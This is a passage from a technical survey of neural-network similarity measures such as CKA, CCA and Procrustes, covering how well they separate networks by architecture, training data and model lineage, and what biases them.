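- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which applies fully connected operations to image patches

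Each of the six architectures served as the target in turn, and all six were candidates each time. The candidate with the correct architecture had a different seed from the target, except for MLP-Mixer, where the two had identical weights. The researchers kept 3,000 units from each target layer to imitate the limited coverage of brain recordings, and used 3,200 images of synthetic objects.

They compared linear CKA with a form of linear predictivity. To measure predictivity, they fitted a ridge regression from each candidate layer to every target unit and took the median correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out images. For each target layer, they gave a candidate network the score of its best layer.

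Linear regression identified the correct architecture for most target layers, but failed on several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, the best match was CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A researcher who had recorded from ResNet18 without knowing its architecture would have wrongly concluded that it had recurrent connections. The correct architecture had the highest CKA score for every target, though some incorrect candidates came close. It led by a clearer margin when the researchers used all target units instead of 3,000.

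CKA's advantage here agrees with its higher d-prime on the 35 networks. But the test includes only one training run for each candidate. The error bars on the CKA scores come from drawing the 3,000 units four times, so they do not show how the result would vary with another training seed. The significance tests for regression treat the 3,000 units of a layer as separate observations, although they all belong to one network. MLP-Mixer adds little evidence because its correct candidate was a copy of the target.

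Han and colleagues next varied the images. They measured success with an identifiability index, which has the same form as the contrastive ratio. It is the difference between the correct candidate's score and the average of the others, divided by the sum of those two values. For every target, synthetic objects, ImageNet photographs and images collected from the web all gave higher values than images of texture and noise. Web images scored as high as ImageNet photographs or higher, even though the targets were trained on ImageNet. Identifiability also increased with layer depth.

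They conclude that more natural images make architectures easier to identify. But there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets. With so few images and thousands of units, regression has little data to fit, and CKA tends to be high even for unrelated representations. A test with 135 natural images would separate the effect of naturalness from the effect of the number of images.

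In the last experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could identify a target's architecture family rather than its exact architecture. Neuroscientists are unlikely to have the brain's exact architecture among their candidates, and usually want to know about a general feature, such as whether the brain uses something like convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two classes did not differ significantly at the 1 per cent level.

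| Target | Layers included in the study | No significant difference: CKA | No significant difference: regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, individual networks from the two classes often overlapped, so the answer could depend on which candidates a researcher included. CKA fails to separate the classes on 15 layers in total, while regression fails on ten, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the 35-network study. The difference comes almost entirely from ViT-L/16.

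Part of the overlap probably arises because the transformer class is so varied. Only four of its 14 members are standard vision transformers. Three are Swin networks, which clustered with ConvNeXt rather than with standard transformers in the fused tree, and the rest are other variants. The 35-network study had an easier task because it treated Swin and ConvNeXt as separate families, each made up of four sizes of one design. Measures that can group such closely related networks may still be unable to separate convolutional networks from attention-based ones in general.

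High similarity alone does not identify an architecture. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet's regression scores for predicting recordings from the macaque visual cortex matched or slightly exceeded its scores for predicting another AlexNet.

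## Separating networks by the dataset they were trained on

To test whether a similarity measure separates networks by their training data, researchers can either run all the networks on the same probe inputs or run each network on its own training data.

The choice of inputs matters because most similarity measures need each row to represent the same input in both networks. If each network processes its own data, row 17 might be a frog for one network and a house number for the other. Shared probe inputs avoid this problem, but they may differ from the data some of the networks were trained on.

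### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 on shared images

Kornblith and colleagues compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten trained on CIFAR-100 and ten untrained networks by calculating CKA between the same layers of different networks. They repeated the comparison with the test images of each dataset as probe inputs, so neither trained group was probed only with images from its own dataset.

Networks trained on the two datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Both groups were much less similar to the untrained networks. Without this comparison, the shared architecture and images alone could have explained the high similarity in early layers.

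A test of separation by training data has to specify the layer. If early layers learn much the same thing from both datasets, a measure that doesn't separate the groups there may be right, and a test that expects separation at every layer would penalise it. Later layers make a fairer test, but a difference there could come from the images or the number of classes, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in both.

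The experiment can't rank similarity measures because Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks using only CKA.

### Comparing networks on their own training data

Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, wanted to compare networks without a shared set of inputs. They trained 33 networks from different random starting weights, with ten ResNet-18s and one ResNet-50 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). The main test used the ResNet-18s, which give 45 pairs within each dataset and 100 pairs between any two datasets.

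They required three orderings when comparing the same block of layers in two networks:

- Networks trained on the same dataset should be more similar than networks trained on different datasets.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks should be more similar to each other than either is to SVHN networks, because both learned from natural images.
- CIFAR-10 networks should be more similar to SVHN networks than CIFAR-100 networks are, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes.

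CKA on activations alone gave high scores within each dataset, but the scores between datasets were low and uninterpretable. We can see why by asking what CKA would be on average if the rows of the two matrices were paired at random:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_XD_Y}}{N-1},\qquad D_X=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions of $X$, and $D_X$ is the effective number of directions. It is 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. With 512 rows, two networks with 20 effective directions each would score 0.04, and two with 100 each would score 0.20. The difference reflects how widely each network spreads its variance, not whether the two networks learned similar things.

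### Adding gradients to the activations

Tang, Maddox and colleagues addressed this by combining activations with gradients. The gradient at a layer describes how the network's loss (its training error) would change if the activations on an image changed slightly. The method has four steps:

- Record each image's activations $F_i$ at the chosen layer.
- Compute the gradient $G_i$ of the loss with respect to those activations. The method averages over possible labels, using the network's own predicted probabilities. It first takes their square roots and rescales them to sum to 1, because with the original probabilities the average gradient would be exactly zero.
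- Reduce every dataset to 512 rows by sketching, a form of random compression. The program assigns each image to one of 512 buckets at random, multiplies its activations and gradient by the same random sign (+1 or −1), and adds them to the bucket's totals.
- Build one table of dot products from the activations and another from the gradients, multiply them entry by entry, and compare the resulting tables of two networks with CKA.

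Before sketching, the combined table is

$$K_{ij}=(F_i\cdot F_j)\,(G_i\cdot G_j)$$

Two images get a large positive entry if their activations point in similar directions and their gradients do too. Sketching is necessary because datasets of different sizes would give tables of different sizes, which CKA cannot compare. Results with 128 buckets did not differ significantly from those with 512.

The average scores satisfied all three orderings with the combined table, but not with activations alone or gradients alone. The combination also worked with normalised Bures similarity, which for these tables equals the quantity $c$ in the angular version of Procrustes. Tang, Maddox and colleagues preferred CKA after a separate analysis of how each measure normalises its scores.

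Two existing methods failed the test:

| Method | How it describes a network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task2Vec | How sensitive the predictions are to each weight, as one long list | Two SVHN networks scored lower than an SVHN network and a CIFAR network |
| Fisher-Rao distance | One number that combines the outputs with their gradients | Separated CIFAR-10 networks from the rest, but not CIFAR-100 from SVHN |

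Task2Vec was designed to compare datasets through a single reference network. In independently trained networks, the weight at a given position has no fixed role, so comparing the networks position by position makes little sense. The Fisher-Rao distance also fails, but because it reduces each network to one number, which can be the same for networks that do very different things.

### How much the three orderings prove

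The first ordering is weak evidence because, in this test, two networks process the same images only if they were trained on the same dataset. The matching images alone can raise the within-dataset scores. Activation-only CKA already shows this pattern, and untrained networks might show it too.

The second and third orderings together require the average for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 to rank first, CIFAR-10 with SVHN second, and CIFAR-100 with SVHN last. An uninformative measure would have a one in six chance of producing this order at a given layer. Training ten networks per dataset makes the averages more reliable but does not add datasets.

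The third ordering is also hard to justify as a statement about training data, because CIFAR-100 photographs are not obviously less like house numbers than CIFAR-10 photographs. The expectation rests entirely on the number of classes, which is a property of the task. It is least plausible in early layers, where Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar despite the tenfold difference in the number of classes.

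The number of classes also affects the gradients directly. A ResNet's last block feeds an averaging step and then a linear classifier, so the gradients at that block can vary in at most nine independent directions for a ten-class network, but in up to 99 for a 100-class network. The measure could satisfy the third ordering by responding to this difference, without detecting anything about the images. Training networks on only ten of CIFAR-100's classes would be a simple way to test this.

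The scores between datasets may have a more general problem. Activations and gradients get the same random signs, which tend to cancel when the two are multiplied, leaving entries with a positive average. The paper's CKA formula does not subtract this average, so two tables with mostly positive entries overlap no matter how their rows are paired.

If this effect dominates, the score for two networks is roughly $r_1r_2$, where $r$ is the average entry of a network's table divided by the root mean square of its entries. If $r$ were 0.9 for CIFAR-10 networks, 0.8 for CIFAR-100 and 0.5 for SVHN, the scores would be 0.72 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.45 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 0.40 between CIFAR-100 and SVHN. These scores satisfy the second and third orderings. But each $r$ describes only one network, so the score would share the weakness of the Fisher-Rao distance. Tang, Maddox and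 colleagues did not test for this. Running every network on all three datasets would help to separate the effect of the training data from that of the probe images.

### Whether similarities hold for other probe inputs

Even with shared probe inputs, the result can depend on which inputs researchers choose. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured this dependence for 64 pretrained vision networks and 23 image datasets. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of networks. They then took two datasets at a time and correlated the two lists of similarities:

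$$\rho_{AB}=\mathrm{corr}\big(s_A,\,s_B\big)$$

Here $s_A$ lists the similarities of all pairs of networks on dataset $A$. A correlation near 1 means pairs of networks that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other. Ciernik and colleagues computed this correlation for every pair of datasets and for groups of networks that share a training objective, training data, architecture or size.

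The training objective had the most effect on how consistent similarities between networks were from one dataset to another. They were more consistent among self-supervised networks than among supervised networks or networks trained on images with text. Training data, architecture and size made no clear difference.

Ciernik and colleagues measured only how consistently CKA ranks pairs of networks within each group across probe datasets. Even if that ranking kept changing, networks trained on the same data could be more similar to each other than to other networks on every probe dataset. Their result therefore does not mean that CKA fails to detect training data.

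The effect of the objective is also hard to isolate because, as Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge, the networks' attributes are often correlated. For example, a network that learns from images with text needs captioned images, so its objective partly determines its training data. Correlation coefficients also tend to be lower in a group whose similarities cover a narrow range, even if those similarities are just as stable as in other groups.

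In the study, similarity scores changed most between probe datasets for pairs of networks with middling average similarity, and changed little for pairs with very high or very low average similarity. If within-group and between-group similarities overlap in this middle range, another set of images could reverse which kind of pair is more similar. A test of separation that uses a single probe dataset would miss this.

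### Recognising language models with a common origin

Developers often start from a published large language model and train it further (fine-tuning), remove parts of it (pruning) or store its weights less precisely (quantisation). Owners of published models have a commercial interest in knowing whether a supposedly new model comes from theirs. Tests of similarity measures compare the results with each model's documented origin.

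*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to test whether suspect models were derived from Llama-2-7b. It compared each model's activations with Llama-2-7b's on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across layers, the average similarity to Llama-2-7b was 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated models. At layer 18, the averages were 0.997 and 0.222. A model fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens still had a similarity of 0.996.

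The gap depended on the probe inputs, as in the vision study. It was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found much less separation with newer models, partly because the number of probe inputs was small. When they generated two unrelated sets of random activations with 200 inputs and 8,192 units, CKA was 0.976, the same value that the formula for randomly paired rows predicts. With so many units, the 200 inputs point in almost unrelated directions, so each input's dot product with itself dominates the two tables of dot products that CKA compares. Debiased CKA, which removes these self-comparisons, was 0.001.

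The correction was not enough for real models. Seven pretrained models with no common origin, including Llama-3.1-8b, Mistral-7b and three Qwen models, had an average debiased CKA of 0.69, and no pair was below 0.61. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so training had made the models more alike. Tang, Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the models learn from similar data with similar objectives.

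They then ran a larger test with 14 source models and 56 candidates from the same seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Each method classified a pair as related if it gave the pair a similarity of at least 0.5. The table shows both error rates for six methods. They tested PCS on slightly fewer pairs because it could not handle quantised models.

| Method | What it compares | Mean, related | Mean, unrelated | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs accepted |
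|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights unaffected by reordering units | 0.933 | 0.003 | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | Activations, with CKA | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Responses along concept directions, with CKA | 0.898 | 0.692 | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention, with CKA | 0.988 | 0.751 | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | Size of the changes from layer to layer | 0.887 | 0.248 | 0% | 0% |

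Tang, Wu and colleagues propose TrFP, which records for each input how much each layer changes the activations, how this amount differs from the previous layer's, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. It made no errors on the 770 pairs, but these come from only seven families, so they provide much less evidence than 770 independent pairs would.

REEF's 100 per cent error rate on unrelated pairs depends on the threshold of 0.5, which is too low for these models. Related pairs still have a higher average similarity than unrelated ones. A higher threshold would reject many unrelated pairs, though it could not eliminate every error. In a smaller comparison of 14 models, even debiased CKA gave Qwen3-1.7b-Base a higher similarity to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7b-Base (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

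In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) collected 34 models, 22 of them with a documented parent, and compared each of the 22 with up to 19 candidates. In their reproduction, REEF, which uses CKA, separated true parents from models of other families with a ROC-AUC of 0.968, a score that does not depend on a threshold. CKA thus ranks related pairs above unrelated ones most of the time, even though its absolute values are misleading.

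Finding the exact parent was harder. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21, while guessing would find it about once in 19 attempts. Close relatives of the parent often score just as high, however. Zeng and colleagues found the parent in all 22 cases with their own method, which needs no activations. It makes small edits to multiple-choice questions and compares how the models' answer probabilities change.

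The results for REEF also vary between studies, even for the same model. For Sheared-LLaMA-1.3b-ShareGPT, a pruned and fine-tuned descendant of Llama-2-7b, Zhang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.97 and Tang, Wu and colleagues report 0.42, although both describe using layer 18 and TruthfulQA. The results may therefore depend heavily on details such as which token supplies the activations. All three studies also introduce their own method, and REEF is a competing method in the two later ones.

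Weights can give more direct evidence of common origin when they are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical test of whether two models' weights are independent. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, it obtained extremely small p-values for all 69 pairs that were not independent. Unlike a CKA of 0.7, a p-value has a defined meaning under independent training. However, the weight comparisons in the table show that heavy fine-tuning or pruning can hide a real relationship.

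These error rates don't measure how well CKA detects differences in training data, because a derived model inherits its parent's weights as well as the effects of its data. *REEF* comes closest to testing this when it compares Llama-2-7b with OpenLLaMA-7b and Amber, which have the same architecture but were trained from scratch on other data, and finds low CKA. The low CKA could also come from the models' different random starting weights, because the comparison included no second Llama-2-7b trained on the original data with a new seed.

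Other work suggests that the seed can leave a lasting trace. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could tell models trained on identical data apart by their generated text, and found that a different seed could be enough. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random starting weights bias a model toward certain tokens, and that this bias remains detectable after training. CKA may be less sensitive to such traces, since it matched layers fairly well across seeds in BERT. Measuring how much of the low similarity comes from the data would require several language models per dataset that differ only in their seed, as in the CIFAR experiments.

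## Why measures fail to separate networks

A measure may fail to separate two groups of networks because their representations really are similar. Often, though, the failure comes from the measure's formula or from how researchers prepared the activations. Several causes can affect the same comparison, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Ignoring every invertible linear map

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of a representation, so it cannot tell representations apart once layers are wide enough. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for every measure with the same invariance. Let $X$ and $Y$ be $N\times p$ matrices of rank $N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs and $p\ge N$ is the number of units. If $m(X,Z)=m(XA,Z)$ for every invertible $A$, then $m(X,Z)=m(Y,Z)$ for any third representation $Z$.

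The proof takes three steps:

- The rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so we can add $p-N$ rows to get an invertible $p\times p$ matrix $X'$. We do the same with $Y$ to get $Y'$.
- The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $X'A=Y'$.
- The first $N$ rows of that equation are $XA=Y$, so $m(X,Z)=m(XA,Z)=m(Y,Z)$.

Centring lowers the required width by one. Centred columns sum to zero, so they span at most $N-1$ independent directions, and the same argument works for any two representations that fill all of them. With three inputs, two units are enough:

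| Input | $X$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−5, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −3) |

The numbers in $Y$ are arbitrary, except that each column sums to zero. Yet $XA=Y$ if the rows of $A$ are (4, 1) and (−5, 2), so CCA gives exactly 1, as it would for almost any other such $Y$. Linear CKA gives 0.59 here, and its value would change with $Y$.

In a separation test, within-group and between-group pairs would then all get the same score. Scores probably tied in the same way when CCA matched exactly one layer in eight on Tiny-10.

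Using more inputs than units, the obvious remedy, is not always possible with the training set, because a flattened convolutional layer can have more units than the set has images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a measure could need more examples than the network learned from. Having more inputs than units is also not enough, since with 10,000 units and 20,000 inputs, the average squared canonical correlation between unrelated layers is still about 0.5.

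Canonical ridge offers a compromise between CCA and CKA. It adds a penalty $\kappa$ that reduces the influence of weak directions. With $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ as the variances along the principal directions $u_i$ and $v_j$ of the two networks, one normalised version is

$$\mathrm{CR}_\kappa=\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_iz_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_iw_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_jz_j^2}},\qquad w_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\quad z_j=\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa}$$

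For two layers of equal width, $\kappa=0$ gives CCA with squared correlations, and a very large $\kappa$ gives linear CKA. The weights have the same form as GULP's, but this formula, unlike GULP, also divides by their overall size.

The drawback is that someone has to choose $\kappa$. Kornblith and colleagues point out that choosing it by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on the number of inputs. They also think tuning the penalty makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

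### A few strong directions decide the score

Linear CKA avoids this problem by keeping the variance of each direction, but it can miss differences in all but the strongest directions. If we compare a representation with a copy that keeps only its $k$ strongest directions, the directions of the two coincide, and CKA's sum over principal directions simplifies to the left-hand formula below. The right-hand formula gives the Procrustes similarity $c$, the nuclear norm of $X^\top Y$ after scaling both matrices to norm 1.

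$$\mathrm{CKA}=\left(\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\right)^{1/2},\qquad c=\left(\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\right)^{1/2}$$

A direction with 100 times the variance of another therefore counts 10,000 times as much in the CKA sums and 100 times as much in the Procrustes sums. CCA counts both directions equally. The next table uses an invented representation with 768 directions. The variance of the $i$-th direction is proportional to $1/i$. The CCA column averages the squared correlations over all 768 directions.

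| Directions kept | Variance kept | CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90% | 1.000 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 115 | 74% | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 23 | 52% | 0.987 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.971 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

Ding and colleagues ran this deletion on BERT, removing principal components from the last layer, starting with the weakest, and training a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. They counted the deletion as detectable by a measure once its distance between the reduced and full representations exceeded its average distance between networks with different seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

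| Measure | Share deleted when detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not register a change larger than that from a new seed until the representation had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues conclude that CKA fails to detect changes outside roughly the ten largest components. Deleting 97 per cent of this layer's 768 components leaves 23. PWCCA responded first, even though its strong reaction to the seed raises its threshold.

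Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds shared only about ten of the 64 directions in the averaging layer, the same as the number of classes. This suggests that CKA might mostly compare how networks separate the classes. But when they calculated CKA within each class and averaged the results, the values were close to those for all images together, so class separation cannot be the whole explanation.

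CKA will be almost the same within and between two groups of networks that differ only in their weaker directions. Procrustes, canonical ridge or GULP with a small penalty would give those directions more influence, but would also pick up more noise from the seed. Such noise was probably why PWCCA failed to match BERT's layers across runs. The measures that gave strong directions the most weight also tended to separate architecture families best, so more equal weights could have made that separation worse.

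### Structure inherited from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any image network, even one with random weights. CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs, so this shared structure raises the score of every pair of networks. Some networks preserve more of the input structure than others, so the scores rise by different amounts and the ranking of pairs can change.

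An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let $K_0$ be the table of dot products between the raw images, $T$ a table of structure that two trained networks have both learned, and $E$ a table that is different for each network. All these tables have norm 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.

| Pair of networks | Each network's table | CKA | CKA without $K_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $K_0+0.2E$ | 0.96 | 0 |
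| Trained | $0.6K_0+0.6T+0.4E$ | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The random networks get the higher CKA because they change the images less. Cui and colleagues found the same reversal in the first layer of ResNet-18 on 20 images from CIFAR-10. Two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had 0.95. With deconfounded CKA, the noisy pair had 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72. Using only 20 images can inflate CKA, so it may account for some of the 0.99.

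Deconfounded CKA removes the input structure by regression. For each network's table $K$, it finds the multiple of $K_0$ that fits best and subtracts it:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K_{0,ij}}{\sum_{i,j}K_{0,ij}^2},\qquad \tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K_0$$

The result can have negative eigenvalues, in which case it is no longer a valid table of dot products. The method therefore removes any negative eigenvalues, rescales what remains, and applies CKA to the two corrected tables.

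Cui and colleagues tested whether this helps recognise trained networks. They compared an ImageNet ResNet-18 with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted a pair as identified if its similarity was clearly above the range for random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling them. The table gives the share of pairs identified against each kind of random network.

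| Block | CKA: noise | CKA: shuffled | Deconfounded: noise | Deconfounded: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7–8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction makes a large difference in blocks 3 and 4 and almost none after that. The later blocks may process the images too heavily for a linear correction to matter, or the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks may really differ there. All 50 pairs share one ImageNet network, so they are not 50 independent successes.

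The regression assumes that input similarity has a linear effect. Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of input similarity barely improved the fit, although it helped slightly in the deepest layers. More seriously, deconfounding can remove similarity that matters. If two networks learn to preserve the same feature of the images, and that feature is also visible in the pixels, the regression subtracts it. Researchers also need a sensible way to calculate similarity between raw inputs, and this is harder to find for sentences than for images of equal size.

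### Few inputs and many units

CKA between unrelated representations rises as the number of units grows relative to the number of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for independent random activations. We can rearrange it as

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{N+1}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{N+1}{q}\right)}}$$

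For two networks of the same width, the formula gives these values:

| Units in each network | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their bias is usually smaller. Still, with 1,000 inputs, wide networks can look more alike than narrow ones only because they are wider. The problem is small in the 35-network study of architecture families, which used 50,000 images. It also matters less when all networks in a test have the same width.

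Murphy and colleagues showed the effect on real data by comparing layers of ResNet18 with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Shuffling the scans so that they were paired with the wrong images barely lowered ordinary CKA but reduced debiased CKA to about zero. Only debiased CKA recovered the known pattern in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later layers.

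Debiased CKA first sets the diagonal of each table of dot products to zero. It then centres the remaining entries $k_{ij}$ with slightly different divisors:

$$\tilde k_{ij}=k_{ij}-\frac{\sum_l k_{il}+\sum_l k_{lj}}{N-2}+\frac{\sum_{l,r}k_{lr}}{(N-1)(N-2)}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

The score is the sum of $\tilde k_{ij}\tilde l_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs, divided by the norms of the two tables, where $\tilde l_{ij}$ is the same quantity for the second network. It can be negative. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that when the inputs of one network are in random order, the score has a mean of exactly 0 and a mean square of exactly $2/(N(N-3))$. With $N = 1{,}000$ inputs, chance scores are typically about 0.0014 from zero, whatever the width. The correction adds almost no computation.

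It does not correct for measuring only some of a network's units, as studies that imitate brain recordings do. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) presents an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and units. Unlike the bias of older estimators, its bias shrinks further when researchers average over repeated samples, but they have to collect those samples.

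### Calibrating scores against shuffled inputs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction that works for any measure. It estimates the chance level for each pair of networks:

- Calculate the similarity $s$ with the inputs in the correct order.
- Shuffle the rows of one network and recalculate the similarity, 200 times in the paper's experiments.
- Find the threshold $\tau$ that marks the top 5 per cent of all these scores.
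- Rescale the original score so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1.

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

In the three-input example, shuffling the rows of $Y$ gives CKA values of 0.59, 0.73 and 0.98, each for two of the six possible orders. The original score of 0.59 is the lowest of these, so it provides no evidence of similarity.

Calibration can also change which pair of networks scores as more similar. Suppose two networks with 2,048 units score 0.75 with a threshold of 0.68, and two with 512 units score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.38, so the narrower pair now scores higher. This can happen only when the thresholds differ between pairs. As *From Plato to Aristotle* points out, debiased CKA and the overlap of nearest neighbours each have the same chance level for every pair. Calibrating them can reverse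 the order of two pairs only when the difference between their scores is about as small as the fluctuations from shuffling.

Taking the highest score over many layers, as Han and colleagues did, adds another bias, because a deeper network has more chances of a high score. To correct for this, one can apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest score, and use those maxima to set the threshold. Calibrating each layer separately and then taking the maximum still leaves scores somewhat inflated.

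The paper applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks to test the claim that representations converge as networks become more capable, even between images and text. For linear CKA, calibration reduced the correlation with the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The result shows that width and depth can produce much of an apparent pattern, but it does not show which measure separates groups best, because these networks had no known groups.

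The main drawback is computation, since 200 shuffles for each of the 595 pairs of 35 networks would require 119,000 extra comparisons. Every pair below its threshold also gets a score of exactly 0, which creates ties. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so it needs restricted shuffles if, for example, many inputs are frames from the same video.

Two random networks can still score well above their calibrated threshold, because both inherit structure from the same inputs. Calibration does not remove the effect of this structure, since shuffling destroys it along with everything else the networks share. Debiasing also does not separate networks that have learned similar things, as the comparison of unrelated language models showed.

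Using more inputs reduces the bias directly and makes scores more stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), an earlier version of Ciernik and colleagues' study of 23 image datasets, reports that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images. RBF CKA with $\sigma$ at 0.2 times the median distance still varied slightly more than linear CKA, even with 30,000 images. But a full table of similarities for 30,000 images has 900 million entries.

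### Outliers and shifted groups

A single unusual input can also determine the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, study what happens when some of the inputs in a copy of a representation move together. Let a share $\rho$ of the inputs, the set $S$, stay in place while all the others move a distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

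$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\frac1N\sum_i\|X_i\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D_X}$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the mean activation vector over $S$, and $D_X$ is again the effective number of directions. The limit is usually far below 1 because the gap between moved and unmoved inputs becomes the copy's only strong direction.

Centring removes any shift common to all inputs, so moving one input is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. Suppose a representation has 1,000 inputs and 20 equally strong directions, and we move one input of typical length in a new direction, leaving the other 999 in place.

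| Distance moved, in typical lengths | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.09 |
| Limit | 0.004 |

The outlier has to be extreme before CKA collapses. But Davari and colleagues cite earlier work on real networks, which found that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between later layers of very large models. Outliers can therefore also raise the score if both networks share them.

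A larger group of inputs can also move without affecting what the network does. If a straight boundary separates two equally large classes and one class moves parallel to it, the same classifier still works with the same margins. But CKA falls towards 0.45 as the distance grows, if the squared length of each class mean is initially a tenth of the average squared length of the individual vectors and the representation initially has 20 effective directions.

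Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that can make CKA much higher or lower while barely changing a network's behaviour. This matters for tests of whether one language model was derived from another, because a developer might deliberately lower the score. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where nobody is trying to manipulate CKA.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that use only the order of distances, such as which of two inputs is closer to a third. In its experiments, adding increasingly strong noise to 2 per cent of the points eventually reduced CKA almost to zero, both on synthetic points and on 10,000 representations from a vision transformer. The paper proves limits on how much outliers can change the ordinal measures, and these limits depend only on the share of outliers.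 With 2 per cent outliers, about 94 per cent of all sets of three points contain no outliers.

The paper reports the same collapse for mutual nearest neighbours, which is surprising because each unmoved point should keep about 98 per cent of its neighbours if the outliers only move away. Preprocessing may cause the collapse. For example, extreme outliers shift the mean, so centring adds the same large offset to every other point and can change which points are closest by cosine similarity.

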